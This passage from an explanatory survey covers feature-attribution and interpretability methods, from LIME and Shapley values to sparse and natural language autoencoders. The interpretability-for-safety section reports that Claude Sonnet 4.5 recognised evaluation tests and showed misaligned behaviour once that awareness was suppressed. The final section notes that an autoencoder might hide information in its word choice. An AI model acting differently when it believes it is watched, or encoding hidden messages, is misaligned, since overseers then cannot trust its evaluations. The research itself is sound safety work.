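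Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose restricting the shuffle. One of their methods converts every feature to a bell-shaped scale, then predicts the feature of interest from all the others. It shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the results to the original scale. An applicant with high monthly pay would then be assigned a slightly different high income instead of a random one. They prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the real ones if a statistical model called the Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on each other.

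*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted shuffling can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated features, because it estimates the same quantity as removing a feature, retraining the model and measuring the loss of accuracy. For the second lender, annual income would score zero, since monthly pay already supplies the same information. That score is useful for someone deciding which data to collect, but it would mislead someone who wants to know what the current model relies on.

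### Altering one prediction's input: occlusion and LIME

Permutation importance averages over many examples, so it can't explain why the lender refused applicant A. For that, developers use local attribution methods, which usually compare the input with a chosen reference called the baseline. Two invented rules show how much these methods differ. Each rule has two features, with an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0).

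- **Both needed:** f = x₁ × x₂
- **Either enough:** f = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

Both rules output 1 for the input and 0 for the baseline, so there is a difference of 1 to explain.

The simplest method is *occlusion*. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Under the first rule, replacing either feature takes the output from 1 to 0, so both features score 1. Under the second rule, the remaining feature keeps the output at 1, so both score 0. A network that recognises fire engines by either their colour or their ladder would behave like the second rule, so covering one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters.

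Occlusion needs one extra run of the model per feature. For images, people usually slide a patch across the picture instead of covering pixels one by one. Occlusion can miss redundant features, and it can also add new evidence. Du and colleagues note that a network might mistake a green patch for grass.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", changes several parts of the input at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

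1. Divide the input into parts that people can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Switch off random sets of parts, typically thousands of times, and run the model on each altered input.
3. Give each altered input a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²).
4. Use the lasso to choose at most K parts, then fit a weighted linear model to the outputs. The coefficients of this model are the scores.

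The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered input, z′ lists which parts are on, f is the original model and g is the linear one.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The word "Posting" had one of the highest scores, although it comes from the message header and has nothing to do with religion. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

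With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Explaining one prediction from an image network took about ten minutes.

LIME can only explain a prediction in terms of the parts of the input it switches on and off. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they have a sepia tint, switching patches on and off won't reveal that. The straight-line fit may also be poor even close to the input, though LIME can measure and report how poor.

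A less obvious problem is that LIME's scores depend on σ, the width of the neighbourhood. If all four on-off combinations of the two toy features have equal weight, the linear fit gives 0.5 and 0.5 under both rules. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that the baseline hardly counts, the fit gives almost the same scores as occlusion: 1 and 1 under the first rule, 0 and 0 under the second. The model and the input are the same at both widths, and users often have no principled reason to prefer one.

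### Shapley values and SHAP

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a prediction, the method switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and credits each change in the output to the feature just switched. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

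Under the both-needed rule, the first feature to arrive changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so each scores 0.5. Under the either-enough rule, the first to arrive gets all the credit, and again each scores 0.5. The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features arrive before i.

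Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used Shapley values as the basis of SHAP, a family of methods for explaining predictions. They considered all explanations that add up a score for each feature, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- The baseline output plus all the scores equals the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the input scores zero.
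- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The exact calculation requires v for every set of features. With 30 features there are over a billion sets, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets by fitting a weighted linear model, as LIME does, but its weights come from the Shapley formula instead of a chosen σ. With four features, each set of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and each set of two gets 1/8, because a feature's effect is easiest to isolate when almost none or almost all of the other features are present. For collections of decision trees, a faster algorithm called TreeSHAP computes exact values.

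The weak point is v(S), because most models can't run with a feature missing, so the missing features need substitute values. One option is to take these values from other people in the data, regardless of which values the present features have. The other is to use only values that are plausible given the present features. Suppose a model outputs how far an applicant's income is above average, and this applicant is one unit above. The model ignores postcode, but in this town income can be predicted exactly from postcode.

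With the first option, income scores 1 and postcode 0. With the second, knowing the postcode is as good as knowing the income, so each scores 0.5, as under the either-enough rule. Someone checking for discrimination by neighbourhood would get opposite answers from two calculations that are both called Shapley values.

In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) conclude that such differences make the uniqueness proof meaningless in practice. The proof holds only after someone has chosen v. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the second option, but to make the calculation manageable they usually assume independent features, which amounts to using the first.

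Sarpong and Commey describe a continuing disagreement. Some researchers prefer the first option because it reflects only what the model uses. Others object that it tests the model on impossible inputs, such as the pregnant men, and can exaggerate the scores of correlated features. The first option seems better for debugging, since a developer mainly needs to know what the model responds to, but part of a score may come from inputs that never occur.

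### Gradients and integrated gradients

Occlusion, LIME and Shapley values need only a model's outputs. With access to a neural network's internals, a developer can get scores much faster from its gradients. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, computes the gradient of the output with respect to every input in one pass forward through the network and one pass back. This takes about the same time whether the input has ten features or a million. The score is the size of the gradient, or the gradient multiplied by the input:

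φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (1, 1), the both-needed rule has a gradient of 1 for each feature. The either-enough rule has already reached its maximum there, so small changes have no effect and both gradients are 0. The same thing happens in real networks. A network's score for "fire engine" may be so close to its maximum that making a pixel slightly brighter or darker barely changes it. The relevant pixels then have gradients near zero, and the heat map highlights irrelevant ones.

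Gradient heat maps are also noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many slightly altered copies of the image, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies. Grad-CAM scores coarse regions instead of pixels. It uses gradients to weight the patterns found by a late layer of the network, then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

*Integrated gradients* deal with the flat region by starting at the baseline, before the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan move from the baseline x′ to the input x in a straight line and add up the gradients along the way:

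IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the way travelled, and the point at α is (α, α). For the either-enough rule, the sum of the features is 2α, so the gradient is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. The average gradient is 0.5, so each feature scores 0.5. For the both-needed rule, the gradient is α, which also averages 0.5.

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. Computers approximate the integral with a sum over a number of steps, and developers can tell they need more steps if the scores don't add up. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000.

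Every smooth path from the baseline to the input gives scores with the same total, but different paths can divide that total differently among the features, so completeness doesn't determine a uniquely correct split. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Shapley values also treat them equally, by averaging over many paths that change one feature at a time, but the two methods can give different scores.

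For f = min(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients give x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. Shapley values give each 0.5, because raising either feature alone from the baseline leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

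The straight line may also pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as half-faded photographs. The network's gradients at these inputs can affect the scores, even though nobody would give it such inputs in practice.

### Relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) treats the output as a quantity to hand back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the inputs. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

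Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and received contributions of 3 and 1, it passes 1.5 and 0.5 back to the two contributing units, respectively. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the output. The method takes about as much computation as a gradient.

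The basic rule produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and the same relevance of 2 becomes 60 and −58. A common remedy is to add a small number, ε, to the denominator. If ε is 0.9, the shares become 6 and −5.8. These are smaller, but they add up to 0.2 instead of 2, so some of the relevance is lost. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers, and the heat map depends on their choices.

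Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that LRP can give different scores for two networks with identical outputs. In one of their examples, the first network computes max(0, x₁) and then subtracts 1, while the second subtracts 1 first, computing max(0, x₁ − 1). After the final step the two networks agree on every input, but LRP distributes relevance differently in each. Gradients don't have this problem, because they depend only on the function that the network computes. Whether it is a flaw depends on the purpose. A developer studying a particular network may want the scores to reflect its internal steps, but an applicant who has been refused is unlikely to accept a reason that changes when an engineer rearranges the arithmetic.

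LRP needs extra rules for transformers because an attention layer multiplies two computed quantities, the attention weights and the activations, while LRP's original rules assume that one factor is a fixed weight. In 2024 Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP, which splits the relevance of such a product equally between the two factors, as Shapley values do for the both-needed rule. AttnLRP also has rules for the step that turns raw attention scores into weights and for the layers that rescale activations. It needs only one forward and one backward pass, which makes it practical for large language models, where a prompt may have thousands of tokens. But the equal split is a convention, so AttnLRP's heat maps partly reflect that choice.

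### Learned masks

The last family searches for a small part of the input whose removal destroys the prediction. The search adjusts a *mask*, which specifies for each feature a share mᵢ between 0 and 1 to replace with the baseline. It minimises

f(x after masking) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ + μ × roughness

The first term rewards lowering the output, the second penalises removing too much, and the third, used for images, penalises ragged masks. Without the third term, the search may find scattered pixels that fool the network but mean nothing to a person.

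Masks can find features that act together. With λ at 0.1 and no roughness penalty, the best mask for the both-needed rule removes one feature, which can be either of the two, for a loss of 0.1. For the either-enough rule, the best mask removes both, for a loss of 0.2. But if λ is above 0.5, removing both gives a higher loss than leaving the output at 1, so the best mask removes nothing.

Du and colleagues say that one explanation takes hundreds of forward and backward passes. Researchers have reduced this to a single pass by training a second network to predict the mask, but then someone has to check whether its predictions are right.

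### Why the scores differ

These are the results for the two toy rules:

| Method | Both needed | Either enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Learned mask (λ = 0.1) | Removes one feature | Removes both features |

All of these calculations are correct, but they measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in one feature. Occlusion measures the effect of returning one feature alone to its baseline value. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the whole difference in output from the baseline among the features, and a mask identifies a group of features whose removal would be enough to change the result.

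The choice of method matters in practice because a score of 0.5 looks like a complete answer. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the two rules identical scores, even though removing one feature changes the output under the first rule and not under the second. An engineer who wants to know whether the car will still recognise a fire engine with its ladder hidden should therefore use occlusion. But occlusion is bad at dividing credit, because its scores add up to 2 under the first rule and 0 under the second, when the difference to explain is 1.

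Attribution methods also disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order. Sarpong and Commey argue that such disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share assumptions, including the baseline.

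### How the baseline decides the result

In a linear model like the invented lender's, occlusion, Shapley values with independently filled gaps, and integrated gradients all agree. Each gives a feature its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the baseline value. For applicant A against the average applicant, the scores are:

- Income: 0.05 × (40 − 45) = −0.25
- Debt ratio: −0.05 × (40 − 35) = −0.25
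- Late payments: −0.5 × (1 − 0) = −0.5

They add up to −1.0, the difference between A's score of −0.5 and the average applicant's +0.5. The late payment appears to be the main reason for the refusal.

Two other baselines give different scores. One is all zeros, a common default in software. The other is the average approved applicant, who in this made-up example has an income of 60,000, a debt ratio of 30% and no late payments.

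| Baseline | z of baseline | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | +0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average approved applicant | +1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| All zeros | 0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Income counts most against A when the baseline is approved applicants, but most in A's favour when the baseline is zeros. Every row satisfies completeness, so we can't use completeness to choose a baseline.

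The all-zeros row is the least helpful, since it compares A with someone who has no income and no debt. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. If the lender had recorded income as the difference from 45,000, zero would have meant an average income and A's score for income would have been −0.25. An average baseline avoids this problem, but it gives a score of zero to any feature at its average. An applicant earning exactly 45,000 would learn nothing about income, even though earning more could change the decision.

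For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's output is near zero, such as a black picture. But integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel scores exactly zero. If a network recognised vehicles by their black tyres, the heat map would leave the tyres blank. A blurred copy of the picture or random noise would avoid that, but each is a different way to represent the absence of a vehicle.

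Another approach is to use many baselines and average the scores. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that this differs from using one average baseline, except in linear models. For the both-needed rule with an input of (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 0.5 and the baseline (1, 1) gives each a score of 0, so the average is 0.25. The single average baseline, (0.5, 0.5), gives each feature 0.375.

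The set of baselines still affects the result. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) tested SHAP and integrated gradients on a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The SHAP scores varied between runs and with the background examples used to replace removed inputs, while integrated gradients were steadier. This evidence is weak because Kancharla judged the explanations largely by eye. Text also has no obvious baseline equivalent to a black picture. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a baseline by averaging over the tokens that could have appeared in the same place.

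*The Explanation Game* (2019) argues that the person asking for the explanation should choose the baseline to fit their question. An applicant who wants to know what approved applicants had that A lacked needs those applicants as the baseline. A developer who wants to know what made A's score unusual needs the average of everyone. Someone asking why neighbour B got a loan would use B, and the late payment would then score zero because both A and B have one. If the lender tells A only that income contributed −0.25, A can't tell which of these comparisons the lender made.

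## Reading what a network's internal states represent

If a heat map highlights a fire engine's ladder, the network may have an internal state for ladders, for fire engines or only for parallel bars. The developers of the self-driving car would want to know which, because a network that responds to parallel bars will also respond to scaffolding. To find out, they have to examine the activations between the input and the output. The oldest methods examine individual *neurons*, the units in a layer that each compute a single number.

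### Images that maximise a neuron's activation

*Activation maximisation* is a search for the input to which a neuron responds most strongly. Du and colleagues write its goal as

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) is a *regulariser*, which penalises unnatural images, and x* is the image with the highest total. The search follows gradients, as training does, but it changes the image and leaves the network alone:

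1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network and compute a(x) − R(x).
3. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every pixel.
4. Move each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the total.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the total stops rising.

Suppose the image is a single pixel with value x, the activation is 3x and the penalty is x². The gradient of the activation minus the penalty is 3 − 2x. If each step is a quarter of the gradient, x moves from 0 to 0.75, then to 1.125 and 1.3125, and approaches 1.5. Without the penalty, x would keep growing.

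With a weak regulariser, the result often looks like coloured static, even though the neuron responds to it very strongly. This happens because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in activation. Suppose a neuron multiplies 50,000 brightness values, each between 0 and 1, by weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 5. Hardly anyone would notice the change, but it could affect the neuron more than a real fire engine would.

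*Image priors*, which are mathematical descriptions of what natural images look like, steer the search away from such pictures. Simple priors penalise large differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image slightly after each step. A stronger kind uses a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts the list instead of the pixels, so it can reach only pictures that the generator can produce. Du and colleagues say that generators improve the images significantly, but generators also make the images harder to interpret. If the result is a red vehicle with wheels, the neuron may respond to wheels, or the generator may add wheels to every vehicle.

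Du and colleagues report that neurons in the early layers of image networks respond to corners and textures, those in middle layers to parts such as faces and legs, and those in late layers to whole objects or scenes. Text needs a different approach because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. Researchers usually search a large body of text for the passages that activate a neuron most. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 that found neurons tracking quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

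### Why single neurons are poor units

Most neurons are harder to describe. *An Intuitive Explanation of Sparse Autoencoders* mentions a neuron in a language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests from web browsers and Korean text. Activation maximisation can hide this problem because each search ends at one image, so a search on a neuron that responds to both fire engines and tomatoes may produce only an image of a fire engine.

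The usual account of such neurons is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of activations. An invented layer with two neurons can hold three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fire engines | 1 | 0 |
| Korean text | 0 | 1 |
| Academic citations | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to fire engines and citations, and neuron 2 responds to Korean text and citations, so neither neuron represents a single concept. Each concept instead has a *direction*, which is a fixed ratio between the two activations. If a citation produces activations of 0.6 and 0.8, a Korean article that mentions fire engines could produce the same values, and later layers could not tell the two apart.

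A network can tolerate this if the concepts rarely occur together, and most concepts are rare. The birthplace of a particular celebrity may come up less than once in a billion training tokens, so a neuron reserved for it would almost always be inactive.

### What a probe does and does not prove

Someone who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction with a *linear probe*. The procedure has four steps:

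1. Collect some texts that contain the concept and some that do not.
2. Run the network on each text and save the activations of one layer, usually at the last token.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from the activations whether the concept is present.
4. Measure its accuracy on new texts.

The probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each activation, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The weights give the direction.

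An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum of the layer's activations can predict the label, at least on texts like those in the test, but not that the network uses this information. For example, a lender's network might represent the language an application is written in, and a probe could detect it accurately, even if the language had no effect on the decision.

A probe may also detect something other than the concept its builder intended. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined a dataset for distinguishing ChatGPT's writing from people's. The ChatGPT passages were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers ran a probe trained on this dataset over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it responded most strongly to punctuation.

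A more complicated probe may learn the task itself instead of reading off information the network already represents. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing for this with a *control task*, which gives each word a random label. The network cannot contain those labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Its accuracy on the real task is then weaker evidence of what the network represents.

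Researchers can test whether a network uses a direction by adding it to the activations, or subtracting it, and observing the output, a technique called *steering*. If adding the direction for Korean text makes a model write in Korean, then the direction affects the output, which no probe could establish.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe requires somebody to choose a concept and collect labelled examples. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, looks for directions without either. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of learned directions, called features:

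z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The first line is the encoder, which computes how active each feature is. The second is the decoder, which multiplies every feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original activations and the copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, the same one the lasso applies to weights, and it favours descriptions with few active features.

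In the two-neuron layer, activations of 0.6 and 0.8 have two exact descriptions. One is 0.6 of fire engines plus 0.8 of Korean text, which has a penalty of 0.14 if λ is 0.1. The other is 1.0 of academic citations, which has a penalty of 0.10, so training favors it. The SAE would set this feature to 0.95 instead of 1.0, because that lowers the penalty by more than it raises the error. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Either way, the method treats the description with the fewest active features as correct, which is wrong for the Korean article about fire engines.

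Real SAEs are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google. The layer they studied has 2,304 activations per token. Each SAE had 73,728 features, of which about 80 to 320 were active at a time, and took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor.

The features come unlabeled, so software labels them. It collects up to 15 passages that strongly activate a feature, asks a language model what they have in common, and uses the answer as the label. A second language model then receives the label and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The label's score is the accuracy of these predictions, and random guessing would score 0.5.

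This procedure can produce a label that is too broad, too narrow or simply wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature had the label "mentions of living rooms", which was too broad. Its AUC was 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the feature was most active for English and completely inactive for French.

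Steering provides better evidence that the model uses a feature. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the resulting chatbot mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Examples like this made SAEs popular, but they did not show that SAEs were better than simpler methods.

### Tests against simpler methods

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, saved its activations at the last token, and trained logistic regression and four other standard classifiers on them. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

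The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, first with SAE probes among the options and then without. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

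The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor. They tested them with as few as two training examples, classes of very unequal size, and random errors in up to half the labels, and found no meaningful improvement on average. On eight test sets that differed from the training data, such as the translated sentences, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression.

An earlier study by Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets, but the competing probes still used only the last token. When those probes could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for SAEs disappeared after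 the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful. Their training set contained 4,046 harmful and harmless requests. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get past a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some requests harmless by adding an instruction, such as to count the words. A second set of 3,850 examples came from different sources and included jailbreaks and instructions absent from the training set.

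A linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the second set. No single SAE feature matched it, even after the team trained the SAEs further on conversations. Probes with five or more SAE features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but transferred less well to the second set, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. A linear probe trained on an SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the second set than one trained on the original activations.

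The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, one of the best SAE features for separating the two classes responded to question marks, because only the harmless requests included questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from fixing a flaw that an SAE had revealed.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual measures can distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. They first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 directions active at a time. Some directions were common and others rare, as in real text. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can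 therefore have a low reconstruction loss and still miss most of the directions.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with parts held at or near random values. In one version the decoder's directions stayed random, and in another the encoder's weights did. In a third, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. These are the main scores:

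| Measure | What it tests | Fully trained SAE | Constrained SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | How well a label predicts a feature's activity | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | How well single features detect known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

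These results don't show that trained features are no better than random ones. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which allows a lot of learning in a space where two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The encoder could also learn. With completely random decoder directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Sparse probing was the weakest measure, since the version with a random decoder matched the trained SAE at one setting. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of SAEs.

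### The case for discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known reply to the negative results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*. They point out that in every failed test, someone chose a concept in advance and wanted to detect, produce or remove it. Many methods can do that. A logistic regression can detect harmful intent if it is given examples, but it can't list concepts nobody thought to label.

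In their main example, the researchers train an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, select the features that best predict how many readers engage with a headline, and have a language model label those features. Each label is a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. The evidence comes from an earlier paper by the same group.

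Another team used SAEs to compare two versions of the language model OLMo 2. Among other differences, they found that the larger version was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", which researchers would be unlikely to test for in advance.

Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features matter less when researchers only use them to generate hypotheses. If a feature misses half the relevant headlines, a detector built on it fails, but a researcher can still check the feature's label against the data. This answers much of the criticism for research on headlines. It helps less with claims about a model's own concepts, because a label can predict readers' behaviour without matching anything a language model uses. Researchers still need to intervene on the model to test those claims.

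Methods simpler than SAEs can also make discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues first noticed a difference in punctuation between ChatGPT's writing and people's by using an SAE, then found the same difference with a logistic regression probe. They concede that a single probe reveals only the most important difference, while an SAE can separate many.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made a different objection to the DeepMind study. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that transfer better, because the study tested whether classifiers work better when they use only a few human concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggested the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues themselves became unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have performed better.

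Marks also observed that a linear probe used only as a classifier is not really an interpretability method. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 can detect harmful requests without giving a developer any information about why the model responded as it did. The result is therefore as much evidence of how seldom developers need interpretability for detection as it is evidence about SAEs.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

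Smith and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team would give SAE research a lower priority. Late in 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would work on specific safety problems instead. It advised researchers to choose a task with a measurable result, try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only if those fail. The simple methods include prompting, probes, steering and reading the reasoning that a model writes out.

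The team's leading example comes from Anthropic's usual tests for misaligned behaviour, run before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two prompts, one about being tested and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction, despite years of work on them.

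Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, summed up its experience with SAEs in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He said SAEs are good at suggesting hypotheses about a system nobody understands yet, but do worse than probes and steering when the concept is already known. Peng and colleagues take a similar position, and the two groups differ mainly on how much research SAEs deserve.

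A measurable task can also mislead. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss real deception. More generally, solving a task may not require an explanation. Subtracting the difference made Anthropic's tests useful again, but the researchers still understood little about how Sonnet recognised a test. The DeepMind team presents being able to solve a task without an explanation as an advantage, and it may be one for controlling a model, but it doesn't help a developer who needs to know where a behaviour came from.

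### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that replaces the list of features with ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which still compresses activations and then reconstructs them, as other autoencoders do.

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts, and both begin as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives one token's activations from one layer, inserted into its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and tries to produce the original activations. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

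L = E[ ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖² ]

Here h is the original list of activations, AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor and E means the average over many activations. The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained. To calculate it, they divide L by the error from always guessing the average activations, then subtract the result from 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7.

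The verbaliser and reconstructor need a *warm start*, because an untrained verbaliser has never received activations in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers cut off passages at random points and asked another Claude model to describe what a language model would need to consider to predict the next word. They trained the verbaliser to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. After this training, the reconstructions usually explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations.

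After that, the two parts train together. The reconstructor learns from its errors by gradient descent. Gradients cannot pass through a choice of words, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activations, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely. The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

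The loss does not require a description to be true or even readable. In early experiments without a warm start, some verbalisers began writing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. A verbaliser could also encode information in its choice of words rather than in their ordinary meaning. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning.

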